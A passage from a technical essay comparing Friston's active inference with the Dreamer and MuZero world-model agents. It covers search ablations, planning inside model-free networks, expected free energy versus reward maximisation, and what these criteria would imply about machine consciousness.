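where β, which starts at 0.5, is the weight on planning. It rises when the planner is more certain than the learned table about what to do, and falls when the table is more certain. Suppose the table gives "left" a probability of 0.8 and the planner gives it 0.2. With β at 0.5 the two cancel out and "left" gets 0.5. With β at 0.25 it gets 0.67. In the maze experiments, β never rose above 0.5, even for the agent that planned 50 steps ahead. The agents came to rely more on experience, but those that planned further learned the maze faster.

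These results show that an agent can act from a stored table and still belong to active inference, but not that such an agent has a deep model. Friston's example of a system with a thin model, a virus, also minimises free energy. Counterfactual learning adjusts the table according to what followed the actions the agent actually took, much as the model-free learner in the corridor does, so despite its name it doesn't simulate alternatives. Dreamer's training is better described as counterfactual, because it scores actions that the agent may never have taken.

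### Why natural selection is not an agent

Friston has to draw a similar distinction for evolution, because he accepts that natural selection is a kind of inference, and evolution would be conscious if inference were enough for consciousness. In this inference, each type of organism is a hypothesis about what can survive in a given environment, and its fitness is the evidence for that hypothesis. The equation biologists use to describe how successful types spread is even formally equivalent to a Kalman filter.

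He thinks natural selection probably isn't conscious, because it chooses among competing systems that already exist. It reduces present surprise but not expected surprise, which would involve weighing how the alternatives would turn out. A conscious creature instead chooses among futures that it simulates within itself.

Dreamer's training resembles natural selection in some ways. The actor samples actions at random, and those that turn out better than average become more common. The resulting disposition, like an inherited reflex, works without any record of the alternatives it replaced. But Dreamer's own model simulates the outcomes, so Dreamer can become less likely to go up from B without ever having done so, whereas natural selection can eliminate a bad response only after some organism has produced it.

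Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent combines evolution and simulation even more closely. The survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) notes that they evolved its policy and that it did no planning when it acted. Their program generated many variants of a small controller, scored each one, and produced new variants from the best. In one experiment, it scored them entirely inside the learned model. This was selection among competing systems, as in evolution, but it depended on simulated futures, as in Friston's conscious creatures.

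Friston doesn't discuss such a case, so we have to decide which of his two contrasts matters more. His argument about time favours the contrast about simulated futures, because the argument applies equally to a system that adjusts a single policy and to one that scores a population of controllers. On this reading, training in imagination belongs with the vegan, while the trained actor on its own belongs with the virus because it responds well without simulating anything.

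### What search adds during play

The difference between the two agents would matter less in practice if MuZero's search rarely improved its moves. Hamrick and colleagues tested this in 2020 on eight tasks: two Atari games (Ms. Pacman and Hero), three simulated control problems (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid), 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman. They trained versions of MuZero that used the search for different purposes. On their scale, a policy with random weights scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100.

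| What the agent used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one-step lookahead to compute learning targets) | 46.7 |
| Computing learning targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100 |

The version that scored 90.3 used search in training but acted from its policy network alone, so it is roughly comparable to Dreamer. Training with search had therefore already given the policy most of the benefit of planning. Search at test time helped substantially only in Acrobot and 9×9 Go. In a separate comparison on the seven tasks other than Go, fully trained agents scored 7.4 points higher with their usual search than with none.

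More search didn't reliably help. With 625 simulations per move, the median score across the same seven tasks was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points, although Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, partly because the simulator has information that the player can't see. Breadth-first search, which tries every action without guidance from the policy, did very badly even with the real simulator, probably because the value network makes larger errors for actions the agent rarely takes. A later study by He and colleagues found the same weakness in MuZero's learned model.

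Hamrick and colleagues also repeated some of the experiments with a version of MuZero that learned to reconstruct its observations. The overall pattern didn't change, so MuZero's lack of a decoder doesn't by itself explain the small gain from search.

These experiments are several years old and covered agents that learned one task at a time, in environments that were mostly fully observable and deterministic. Hamrick and colleagues warned that popular test environments may not demand much reasoning. When the test closely resembles the training, a good learned policy is hard to improve on.

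Alver and Precup compared decision-time and background planners when the model is wrong or the task changes. In a small grid world, they gave each planner a series of hand-made models, from very misleading to exact. The decision-time planner made one improvement to a fixed policy, while the background planner optimised fully against the model. The decision-time planner did better when the model was misleading, because it relied on the model less, and the background planner did better when the model was accurate.

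When the planners used neural networks, the decision-time planner matched or beat the background planner in several small mazes. Learning from simulated experience slowed the background planner, and when it learned from only simulated experience, it sometimes failed to reach good performance. Alver and Precup then trained both agents on one set of mazes and tested them on others that looked different. The decision-time planner did significantly better at every level of difficulty because it could improve its policy in the new maze before it had learned anything there.

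Alver and Precup's background planner simulates one step at a time, whereas Dreamer simulates about 15. In Hamrick and colleagues' tests on new Minipacman mazes, search with the learned model brought only very slight gains, which disappeared when the search became too large. The two studies are consistent if search helps in a new task only when the model still predicts that task well for at least a few steps. Alver and Precup made this assumption explicitly. This condition also qualifies the claim of Zidan and colleagues that search lets an agent adapt to unfamiliar states, because learned models tend to be least reliable in those states.

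More recent work adds search to policies that are already trained. Spieler and Behnke's method starts from a trained agent's current latent state and rolls out its policy five times, for three steps each. It uses the world model to calculate how small changes to the actions would alter the predicted return, then adjusts each sequence to increase that return. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted return when several value networks disagree. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process at the next step. The method evaluates the model 15 times per action, compared with 9,216 times for the sampling planner it replaces.

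On 24 simulated control tasks, this performed significantly better than the policies alone. Most of the experiments used TD-MPC2 and a variant called BMPC, which have learned latent models without decoders, but Spieler and Behnke also tested the method with Dreamer. The gain depends on how good the policy already is. They note that TD-MPC2's policy network is much weaker than its planner, so planning can add a lot. MuZero's policy network learns to imitate its search, which helps explain why Hamrick and colleagues found a smaller gain.

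SafeDreamer adds online planning to Dreamer's actor and critic to find action sequences that earn a high reward with few safety violations. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* cites the progress from Dreamer to agents like TD-MPC as evidence that using a model during play helps. That comparison is weak, because the agents also differ in what their models learn. Spieler and Behnke's experiments are more informative, because they change how the agent chooses its actions and can leave the trained networks unchanged.

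### Can a policy contain a model?

All this assumes that a policy without rollouts contains no predictions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions it must contain them. The proof concerns an agent that receives a goal as input and acts to reach it. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach this state, then that one", or choices between sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

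If the agent meets this standard, anyone who can observe its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities from them. For a transition with true probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.075 for one that can handle goals of depth 101. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

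The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever turns on a light 70% of the time. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times, and its first action must commit it to one of two goals, getting the light more than k times or getting it at most k times. A competent agent will choose "more than" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90, and will switch at about 70. We can estimate the probability from the point where it switches, even if we can't see inside the agent.

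Richens and colleagues assume a finite, fully observed environment with at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and a path from every state to every other. In their experiment, which had 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's policy. They construct one that acts optimally whatever the probability of a given transition. This fits Friston's view of when a model becomes necessary, but it concerns what an agent can achieve and is not a matter of definition.

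The theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals in the same world, though, so it doesn't cover Dreamer's actor or MuZero's policy network. Neither takes a goal as input, and each learns to earn one kind of reward. In the corridor, "always go down" is the best policy whether going up from A leads to an exit or into a wall, so nobody could find out from that policy what "up" does.

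Even where it applies, the theorem doesn't show that the agent compares futures. Richens and colleagues note that the policy encodes a model but may not use it to plan. In the lever example, it is the person asking the questions who extracts the probability. The theorem also assumes full observation, so it leaves open what a policy must encode about hidden causes, which are central to a generative model.

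### Planning inside a model-free network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a network can plan without explicit rollouts. The paper studies an agent that plays Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that updates its internal state three times before each move. It learned from 250 million steps of play, without a separate model or any training to predict what comes next.

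Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. This definition drops the requirement for an explicit model. They then looked for each of these steps inside the network.

First, Bush and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, called *probes*, on the network's internal state to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these directions far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

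They also watched these routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some cases the network seemed to drop a short route that wouldn't work in favour of a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra updates. During training, the agent's ability to solve more puzzles with extra time appeared together with these internal plans.

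Finally, they altered the plans in specially built levels with a short and a long route. They added signals to the network's internal state that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent along the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, when the signals concerned its own path, and in 56% to 81% when they concerned the path of a box. Random signals of similar size worked much less often. The plans therefore helped to cause the agent's actions.

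The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that those plans affect its behaviour. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a few other cases, including a network without recurrence, but they leave open whether other kinds of agents learn to plan in other environments. Sokoban also suits this kind of solution because the network's internal state has the same grid layout as the board.

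The study undermines the idea that a model-free agent must be reactive, which Friston and colleagues' use of Q-learning might suggest. It also means that Dreamer's actor might do something like lookahead even though it has no explicit rollouts. But the actor makes a single pass through its network before each action, and Hafner and colleagues trained it on many tasks that need little planning. Without a similar experiment on Dreamer, we have no positive reason to think its actor compares futures.

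### Having a deep model and using one

The observation, future and alternatives conditions concern what a model can predict. A trained Dreamer that keeps its world model can still predict its observations many steps ahead for different actions, even if nothing uses those predictions. PlaNet used a similar model to choose actions at every step, and Spieler and Behnke made a trained agent compare futures with only 15 evaluations per action. It would be odd if such a small addition turned a shallow model into a deep one. A trained Dreamer therefore has a deep generative model, as far as its predictions remain accurate.

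If someone deleted the parts of a trained Dreamer that predict the future, it would lose its deep generative model but keep its skill. Whether it has such a model therefore depends on whether its program still contains those parts.

A trained Dreamer does not count as using its model during play. It fails the selection condition because it doesn't compare the consequences of its possible actions before it takes one. During training, it does use predicted futures to shape its later behaviour, which model-free learners and natural selection cannot do. MuZero meets the selection condition because it searches at every move. Skipping the search would have made little difference to its performance in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, but the condition concerns how an agent chooses, not how much its performance improves as a result.

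People also act from habit, but a commuter who does so can still know where the other roads lead, and will compare routes if the usual one is closed. Paul and colleagues' mixed agent has a simple version of this ability, since its weight on planning can rise when the planner's estimates are more certain than the learned table's. A standard trained Dreamer has no mechanism that resumes imagined rollouts when its learned policy fails.

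## Does it matter that these agents maximise reward?

MuZero meets the selection condition, but it compares futures by predicted reward, whereas Friston's agents pick the action with the least expected surprise. If the criterion requires choosing by expected surprise, MuZero fails it, and so would a Dreamer that planned while it acted. Whether the criterion should require this depends on how differently agents behave under the two scores, and on whether one score requires a model to do more than the other.

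### Expected free energy, written two ways

Active inference scores each policy π (a course of action) by its expected free energy G, and favours policies with a low score. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write G as the sum of risk and ambiguity:

G(π) = KL[ q(s | π) ‖ p(s) ] + E_q[ H[ p(o | s) ] ]

- q(s | π) is the agent's prediction of the hidden states that would follow from the policy.
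- p(s) is its preference, a probability distribution that is high for the states it seeks.
- The KL divergence between them is the *risk*, which is small when the agent expects to end up where it prefers to be.
- H[ p(o | s) ] is the entropy of the observations that a state could produce. Its average is the *ambiguity*, which is large when one state could produce many different observations.

An agent that minimises ambiguity goes where it can see clearly. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to a person who has lost their keys at night and searches under the streetlight first.

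A second form uses preferred observations and information:

G(π) ≥ −E_q[ ln p(o) ] − E_q[ KL[ q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ] ]

- −E_q[ ln p(o) ] is the expected surprise, which is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers.
- The KL divergence measures how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs. Its average is the expected *information gain*, and the minus sign means that policies from which the agent would learn more get a lower G.

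The right-hand side is in general only a lower bound on G, though other papers use it as the definition. Reward enters through the expected surprise. If an outcome's preferred probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, ln p(o) is the reward plus a constant, so the least surprising outcomes are the most rewarding ones. A reward maximiser's objective lacks the information gain.

Suppose a reward is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent can look at one of two signs. One sign is clean and always correct. The other is so faded that the agent reads "left" or "right" at random. The agent has no preference about where the reward is or which word it reads.

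| | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected surprise | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Faded sign | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Here the two forms give the same G. Each reading has a preferred probability of one half, so the expected surprise is ln 2, or 0.69, for both signs. Only the clean sign tells the agent where the reward is, which offsets this surprise.

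### Looking before choosing

Now suppose the agent can use what it reads. It stands at a fork where one of the two arms holds a reward of 1, and entering either arm ends the episode. Choosing at once returns 0.5 on average. Reading the clean sign first delays the reward by one step, so with γ = 0.9 this plan returns 0.9. An agent that maximises only reward will therefore read the sign first, as long as it plans over its future beliefs.

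The agent has to plan over its future beliefs to recognise the benefit of reading the sign. If it only compares fixed sequences of moves, such as "read, then go left", it predicts a return of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for reading and goes straight into an arm. Instead, it has to consider the plan "read, then go where the sign points", which requires predicting what it would believe after each possible reading. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), by Friston, Hafner and others, describes this as a step from asking "what would happen if I did that" to asking "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that".

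Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, study problems in which an agent can make observations, each with a known penalty, before it commits to a final choice. They prove that minimising a recursive version of expected free energy gives the same behaviour as planning over beliefs to maximise reward plus information gain, with a weight of exactly 1 on the information gain. Only observing earns information gain, and it incurs only a fixed penalty. In the fork example, with no penalty for reading, the scores are as follows.

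| What the planner adds up | Choose at once | Read the sign first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, over fixed sequences of moves | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Reward, over plans that depend on the reading | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reward and information, over fixed sequences | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| Reward and information, over plans that depend on the reading | 0.5 | 1.59 |

Only the planner in the top row ignores the sign, so the information gain can compensate for a planner that doesn't account for how it would use what it learns.

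The two objectives lead to different choices when reading the sign loses more reward than it gains. If there is a penalty for reading the sign, a reward maximiser will accept up to 0.4, because that is how much the sign adds to its return. An agent that also values information gain will accept up to 1.09. It will therefore read the sign at a penalty of 0.8, even though the sign adds only half that to its return. The choices can differ even when the information is useless and there is no penalty. Suppose the agent already knows that the reward is on the left, and the sign shows only the colour of a distant room. A reward maximiser takes the reward immediately. The other agent reads the sign first, because the information gain of 0.69 plus the delayed reward of 0.9 is more than the immediate reward of 1.

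Cooper and Velasquez found this kind of over-exploration in a test problem where the penalty for a wrong choice equalled the reward for a right one. The weight on information gain that earned the most reward was 0.5 in three of five environments and 1 in the other two. But information gain helped a lot when the agent could choose between several kinds of observation and couldn't plan far ahead. On an 8-by-8 grid world, they report a success rate of 66.5% with it and 2.5% without it.

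They present the fixed weight as an advantage because nobody has to tune it, but its effect depends on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, a nat of information counts for a tenth as much relative to reward. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, make this scale explicit by setting the preferred probability of a state in proportion to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β says how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. At the fork, the most reward the agent would give up to see the sign is then 0.4 + 0.69/β. That is 1.09 when β is 1 and 0.47 when β is 10, and it approaches 0.4, the value for a reward maximiser, as β grows. Çatal and colleagues had a similar problem with the car on the hill. The width they chose for the preferred distribution determined the size of the risk term, and a narrow one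 would have made that term so large that the uncertainty term had little effect, so they added a weight and set it by hand.

### Scoring states and scoring beliefs

Advocates of active inference sometimes also say that it differs from reinforcement learning by scoring beliefs rather than states. *Sophisticated Inference* claims that active inference replaces value functions with functions of beliefs.

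The fork shows why this could matter. The best possible return is 1 whether the reward is on the left or the right. An agent that scored each state by its best possible return and averaged over its belief would calculate a score of 1 whether or not it had read the sign, so reading would seem pointless. Scoring the belief itself shows the benefit of reading. If b is the probability that the reward is on the left, the best the agent can expect by choosing now is the larger of b and 1 − b, which is 0.5 before it reads the sign and 1 afterwards.

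But this second score contains only reward. Engineers have long planned over beliefs when the state is hidden, and Cooper and Velasquez start from that framework. Reinforcement learning can therefore score beliefs too. The claim that it does not is fair only for an agent that treats its latent state as the true state of the world. Whether MuZero and Dreamer do so depends on what their latent states contain.

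Before the agent reads the sign, Dreamer's recurrent state h summarises a history that doesn't show where the reward is, so the dynamics predictor can give each reading a probability of one half. When a rollout includes reading the sign, Dreamer samples one of the two readings as the random part z. The actor receives z and can learn to turn towards the reward. Once it has, about half the rollouts go left and half go right, all of them earn the reward, and the imagined return for reading is 0.9. Dreamer can therefore learn to look first, although its objective has no term that rewards gaining information.

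Dreamer's critic evaluates an agent's belief only to the extent that h encodes it. An agent that has read the sign will have a different h from one that hasn't, and the critic can learn to assign a higher value to the informed agent's h. But Dreamer's training doesn't require h to encode the belief accurately, and the critic assigns a higher value to being well informed only if that leads to more reward.

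The distribution used for the random part of the latent state also matters. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* points out that a single Gaussian can blend "left" and "right" into a middle path that doesn't exist. In the paper's chase game, an agent with a Gaussian latent state tended to freeze briefly when its pursuers changed tactics. DreamerV3's categorical codes avoid this problem because different categories can represent different outcomes.

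MuZero's model has only one latent state for the moment after reading the sign. If the agent turned at random in the past, that state undervalues the sign, as in the earlier coin-toss example, and the search chooses an arm without reading it. If the agent followed the sign, every recorded turn after a reading earned the reward, whether left or right. The search then gives reading its correct value of 0.9, but only because the model has learned that reading the sign puts a reward in both arms.

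In practice this may do little harm. Once MuZero has actually read the sign, its representation function encodes the reading, and the next search can turn the right way. So a deterministic transition can represent the value of reading the sign. But before the sign is read, the transition can't represent that there are two possible readings, how likely each is, or that turning against the sign would fail.

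An information gain term would also have nothing to work on in the original MuZero, since a model that predicts one certain state never expects to learn anything. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) contains a derivation of the general case. When every action has one certain result and the agent observes its state, the recursive expected free energy, with discounting, reduces to

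G(s) = min over a of [ −ln p(s′) + γ G(s′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows action a. This is the ordinary equation for maximising discounted reward, with ln p(s′) as the reward. In Go, where the whole board is in view and every move has a certain effect on it, the two objectives therefore coincide. In other settings, replacing MuZero's objective would change little unless someone also replaced its model.

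### The case that the difference is small

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, derive many objectives from one formula. Hafner is the lead author of the Dreamer papers, and his co-authors here include Friston and Thomas Parr, who also works on active inference. In their framework an agent minimises

KL[ p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ]

where x stands for everything the agent senses, z for its internal variables, and p for the distribution that its behaviour and its inferences actually produce. The target τ serves as both a model of the world and a statement of preferences. Different targets give different agents.

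| What the target contains | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Reward and the environment's own dynamics | Expected reward |
| Reward alone | Expected reward, and variety in what it senses |
| Reward, the environment's dynamics and a fixed prior over actions | Expected reward, and randomness in its actions |
| A model with latent variables, with or without reward | Fit to past observations, and information gain from future ones |

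Dreamer's actor belongs in the third row because it gets a bonus for randomness. At the fork, this bonus rewards the agent for choosing at random between left and right, but not for reading the sign.

The framework puts reward maximisation and curiosity in one family, but it also implies a criticism of Dreamer. Hafner and colleagues argue that an agent with latent representations should also seek observations that are informative about them, because otherwise its objective for the past differs from its objective for the future. Dreamer learns its latent states by predicting past observations, then acts only to maximise reward. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how much this mismatch harms performance.

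The framework also differs from active inference. Its agents try to match a whole distribution of observations, while active inference agents seek the most probable ones. The difference would be greatest if an agent had nothing left to learn. An active inference agent would then settle on the single most probable observation, while the framework's agent would keep sampling all observations in proportion to their probability.

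Proofs by Da Costa and colleagues in 2020 also narrow the gap, for agents that know how their environment works. As β, the strength of the agent's preferences, grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward, and among equally rewarding sequences it keeps the most options open. They also prove that the standard active inference scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is sure to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead, whereas the recursive scheme does so over any finite number of steps. In this limit, then, active inference needs the recursive scheme to be sure of matching ordinary planning for reward over more than one step.

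According to Da Costa and colleagues (2024), control as inference minimises risk but not ambiguity, so it differs from active inference by one term. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives active inference without using expected free energy. His criterion for action differs from expected free energy by an entropy term.

Da Costa and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim, that any reinforcement learning agent satisfying their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. If behaving this way were enough to have a deep generative model, maximising reward could not disqualify any of these agents. But the claim is about behaviour, and the implicit model may exist only in our description of the agent, like the probability distribution we can write down for a thermostat.

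### The case that the difference is real

A single term can change what an agent does, as the effect of the sign showed. Beren Millidge and colleagues have also argued that the curiosity of active inference agents doesn't follow from minimising free energy. Cooper and Velasquez cite Millidge and colleagues' result that simply extending the variational free energy into the future doesn't produce exploration.

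The two signs illustrate the result. When an agent's beliefs are exact, its variational free energy equals its surprise. Either sign will read "left" or "right" with equal probability, so the average free energy after looking is 0.69 for both, and the agent has no reason to prefer the clean one. Expected free energy differs between the signs only because it counts a change of belief as a benefit, whereas variational free energy counts it as a cost.

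This weakens Friston's argument for his criterion. He starts from systems that keep their surprise low and arrives at agents that act to resolve uncertainty. If Millidge and colleagues are right, that step requires a further choice about how to score possible futures. A reward maximiser can ignore a sign that won't help it gain reward and still minimise surprise, at least in the sense that governs perception.

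*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021), also by Millidge and colleagues, compares agents that seek probable observations with agents that try to match a preferred distribution of observations. The formula in Hafner and colleagues' framework is an upper bound on the quantity that the matching agents minimise and, under suitable definitions, a lower bound on the quantity that the probability-seeking agents maximise. The objectives are related but not equal, since an agent that optimises a bound may choose different actions from one that optimises the quantity itself.

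### Dreamer-like agents that seek information

Researchers have also tested the difference by giving Dreamer-like agents a reason to explore. Plan2Explore (Ramanan Sekar and colleagues, 2020) trains several networks to predict the next step and rewards the agent in imagination for going where their predictions disagree. Hafner and colleagues classify this as seeking information about the model's parameters, which amounts to learning the rules of the environment.

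Learning the rules differs from finding out the current state. Once all the networks have learned that the sign reads "left" half the time and is always accurate, they no longer disagree, so Plan2Explore's bonus gives the agent no reason to read the sign on a given day. The information gain at the fork is about a hidden state, the reward's location, so it returns each time someone moves the reward.

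Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Dreamer*, use expected free energy to decide where imagination starts. Mind Dreamer adds a network to DreamerV3, the generator, that takes a stored situation and some random noise and proposes a new latent state to start from. The generator learns to propose states that score well on three counts:

- the reward the agent would collect on the way to the state and afterwards;
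- the information it would gain, which the program discounts more steeply than reward so that the generator doesn't chase distant, unreliable predictions;
- plausibility, which is low if the model is very uncertain about what follows from the state, or if decoding the state and encoding it again gives something different.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input.

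| | DreamerV3 | Mind Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 780.3 | 831.1 |
| Steps to reach 90% of peak performance | 557,600 | 334,700 |

The gains were largest on tasks where rewards are rare. Mind Dreamer's return was 59.8% higher on a task where a one-legged robot must hop, and it learned to swing up a pendulum more than 8.8 times as fast. When Xu and colleagues removed the plausibility requirement, the agent did no better than DreamerV3, and when they removed the information term, it stayed in familiar regions.

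These results favour adding information gain to Dreamer, but they don't separate its effect from that of choosing new starting points. The objective is also more like reinforcement learning with a bonus than like Cooper and Velasquez's untuned version, because it has adjustable weights on reward and information. The plausibility requirement steers the generator away from the places where the model is most uncertain, which a curious agent would want to visit.

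*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* improved on Dreamer with a version that only followed several latent states in parallel. A fuller version, which also tried several actions at each step and kept the rollouts with the best "free energy" (the critic's estimate plus a bonus for disagreement among predictors), did worse. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the two fuller agents scored −53.8 and −26.8, against −9.2 for the better standard agent. The paper attributes this to a critic that overrated unrealistic rollouts early in training. The predictors also soon became nearly identical, so removing the bonus made little difference. These results come from one small game, but they fit those of Kwon and colleagues, whose driving agent planned with a version of expected free energy and still missed obstacles that its model had lost.

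### Depth or use

The planners that Cooper and Velasquez compared had the same model and planning horizon, but they acted differently because they gave information different weights. If reading the sign at the fork reduced reward by 0.5, an agent with no weight on information would walk past it, and an agent with a weight of 1 would read it. Both would predict the same readings and the same rewards. The objective therefore doesn't affect how far ahead a model predicts or how many alternatives it covers, and the selection condition is better without a requirement about which score the agent uses.

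However, an agent can only calculate expected free energy if its model provides the probabilities of its observations, which it needs for ambiguity, and a belief that new observations could update, which it needs for information gain. Dreamer's world model approximates both, and Xu and colleagues could add their objective without changing how the model learns. MuZero's model provides neither. If we required agents to select actions by expected free energy, MuZero would fail because of what its model leaves out, which the observation condition already partly covers.

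Over long training, the objective can also affect the model itself. An agent that pursues only reward gathers most of its data from its habitual behaviour, and its model's predictions tend to be worst for actions it rarely takes. An agent that seeks information gathers more varied data, which should help its model predict a wider range of actions well. Mind Dreamer doesn't yet show this, because Xu and colleagues measured returns and the plausibility of the imagined starting points, but not whether the model became more accurate about unfamiliar actions. The world model learns only from real experience, so the imagined starting points can improve it only by changing where the agent goes next.

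## What would meeting the criterion show about consciousness?

If an agent met every condition for depth, including selection, Friston would call it more than a capable planner. He argues in a 2018 essay that the mind begins where inference gains temporal thickness or counterfactual depth, and that consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future". Taken literally, this account applies to any machine with the right kind of model, including the heating controller that compares possible starting times.

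Friston calls his answer polemic, but his argument for it is more tentative. He argues that inferring the consequences of action requires a model of the future, and then finds it "more plausible" to call systems with such a model conscious, because they have beliefs about what it is like to act. His glossary defines a belief as just a probability distribution, so a belief about acting is a distribution over what would follow. Philosophers, however, use "what it is like" to refer to experience itself. An agent with the dark corridor's tables has beliefs about acting in the glossary's sense, but Friston gives no separate argument that such beliefs come with experience.

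He does offer some evidence from medicine. Researchers often study minimally conscious patients by asking them to imagine an activity, such as playing tennis. This suggests that in people the ability to simulate goes with being conscious. But these patients also have the rest of a human brain. Even if people need this ability to be conscious, it doesn't follow that every system with it is conscious.

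### "Did I cause that or did you?"

Friston also holds that nothing is conscious without being self-conscious, so his remarks about the self are part of the criterion. A self-conscious creature must model the consequences of its own actions and be able to tell itself from others. It can then ask whether it or someone else caused a given sensation.

Dreamer's world model predicts the consequences of actions but takes the actions as given. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes the past action as an input to the model, and none of the model's six components predicts an action.

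Whether Dreamer can tell its own effects from another agent's depends on its training objective. Suppose there is a second agent in the dark corridor, and one time in ten it overrides our agent's move and pushes it one cell down. Our agent is in B, chooses to go up, and the lamp sensor fires. The probability that it was pushed to C is now one half. Dreamer could learn that "up" sometimes leads to C, and so reach the same probability without any variable for who caused the move. If our agent had chosen to go down, it would have ended up in C either way. Dreamer's loss would then not train it to distinguish a step from a push, unless the difference helped it predict something later, such as another push.

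MuZero's model predicts the agent's own behaviour, in a sense. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) describes how it outputs a policy at every step. In board games this policy also covers the opponent's moves, since MuZero learns by playing against itself. Friston suggests that people model each other in a similar way, by assuming that the other person is a "creature like me". But players in Go take turns, so MuZero never has to work out who placed a stone. It could also predict its own moves without representing itself as the one who makes them.

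Neither agent, then, has a component that represents it as the author of a change.

### What other active inference theories add

Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, look for what existing simulations of conscious phenomena have in common. They say that comparing future courses of action normally requires a discrete model, which has a list of possible states, exactly one of which holds at a time. Sensory processing at lower levels can use continuous quantities. They present the discrete model as a requirement for planning, not as a test for machines.

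Dreamer partly fits this description. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that from the second version onwards, Dreamer uses categorical variables instead of Gaussian ones in the random part of its latent state. Each categorical variable takes one value at a time, so its values are mutually exclusive. But ten such variables with 64 values each have more than a billion billion combinations, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that DreamerV2's discrete states rarely repeat for this reason. They work more like a very fine code than a list of situations. The recurrent part of the latent state is still a vector of continuous numbers. MuZero's whole latent state is an array of numbers with no list of alternatives, although Stochastic MuZero adds discrete codes for chance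 outcomes. It would be surprising if changing one type of variable had made the second Dreamer conscious when the first was not.

Whyte and colleagues also describe a simulation of visual awareness that requires more than discreteness. It has two levels that pass precise beliefs in both directions, and the upper level looks far enough ahead to produce a deliberate report of what was seen. The simulation predicted that a valid expectation would weaken a particular brain response to a clearly visible, attended image. A separate research group confirmed this, which supports the simulation as an account of human perception. Standard Dreamer and MuZero have only one level.

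Deane (2021) argues in *Consciousness in active inference* that even selecting actions by expected free energy isn't enough for consciousness. He thinks consciousness arises when a system also estimates how reliable its own model of action is, over timescales from a single movement to its general ability to get what it needs. He calls this "subjective valuation". In one simulation that Whyte and colleagues review, an agent tracked whether events went as planned and relied less on its plans when they didn't, which helped it adapt when a task reversed.

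Standard Dreamer has no such estimate. The version by Wen and colleagues comes closer because it discounts poorly supported imagined rewards. They also tested their method on a world model that learns without reconstructing observations. The resulting agents can treat a prediction as unreliable, but they don't estimate how well they are doing over long periods. MuZero has even less basis for such an estimate, because its model deterministically predicts one latent state for each action.

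Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, set three conditions:

- The system simulates a world model, which determines what it can know or act on.
- Inferences compete to enter that model, and only those that coherently reduce long-term uncertainty get in.
- The system shares its beliefs recurrently throughout, so that the world model contains the knowledge that it exists.

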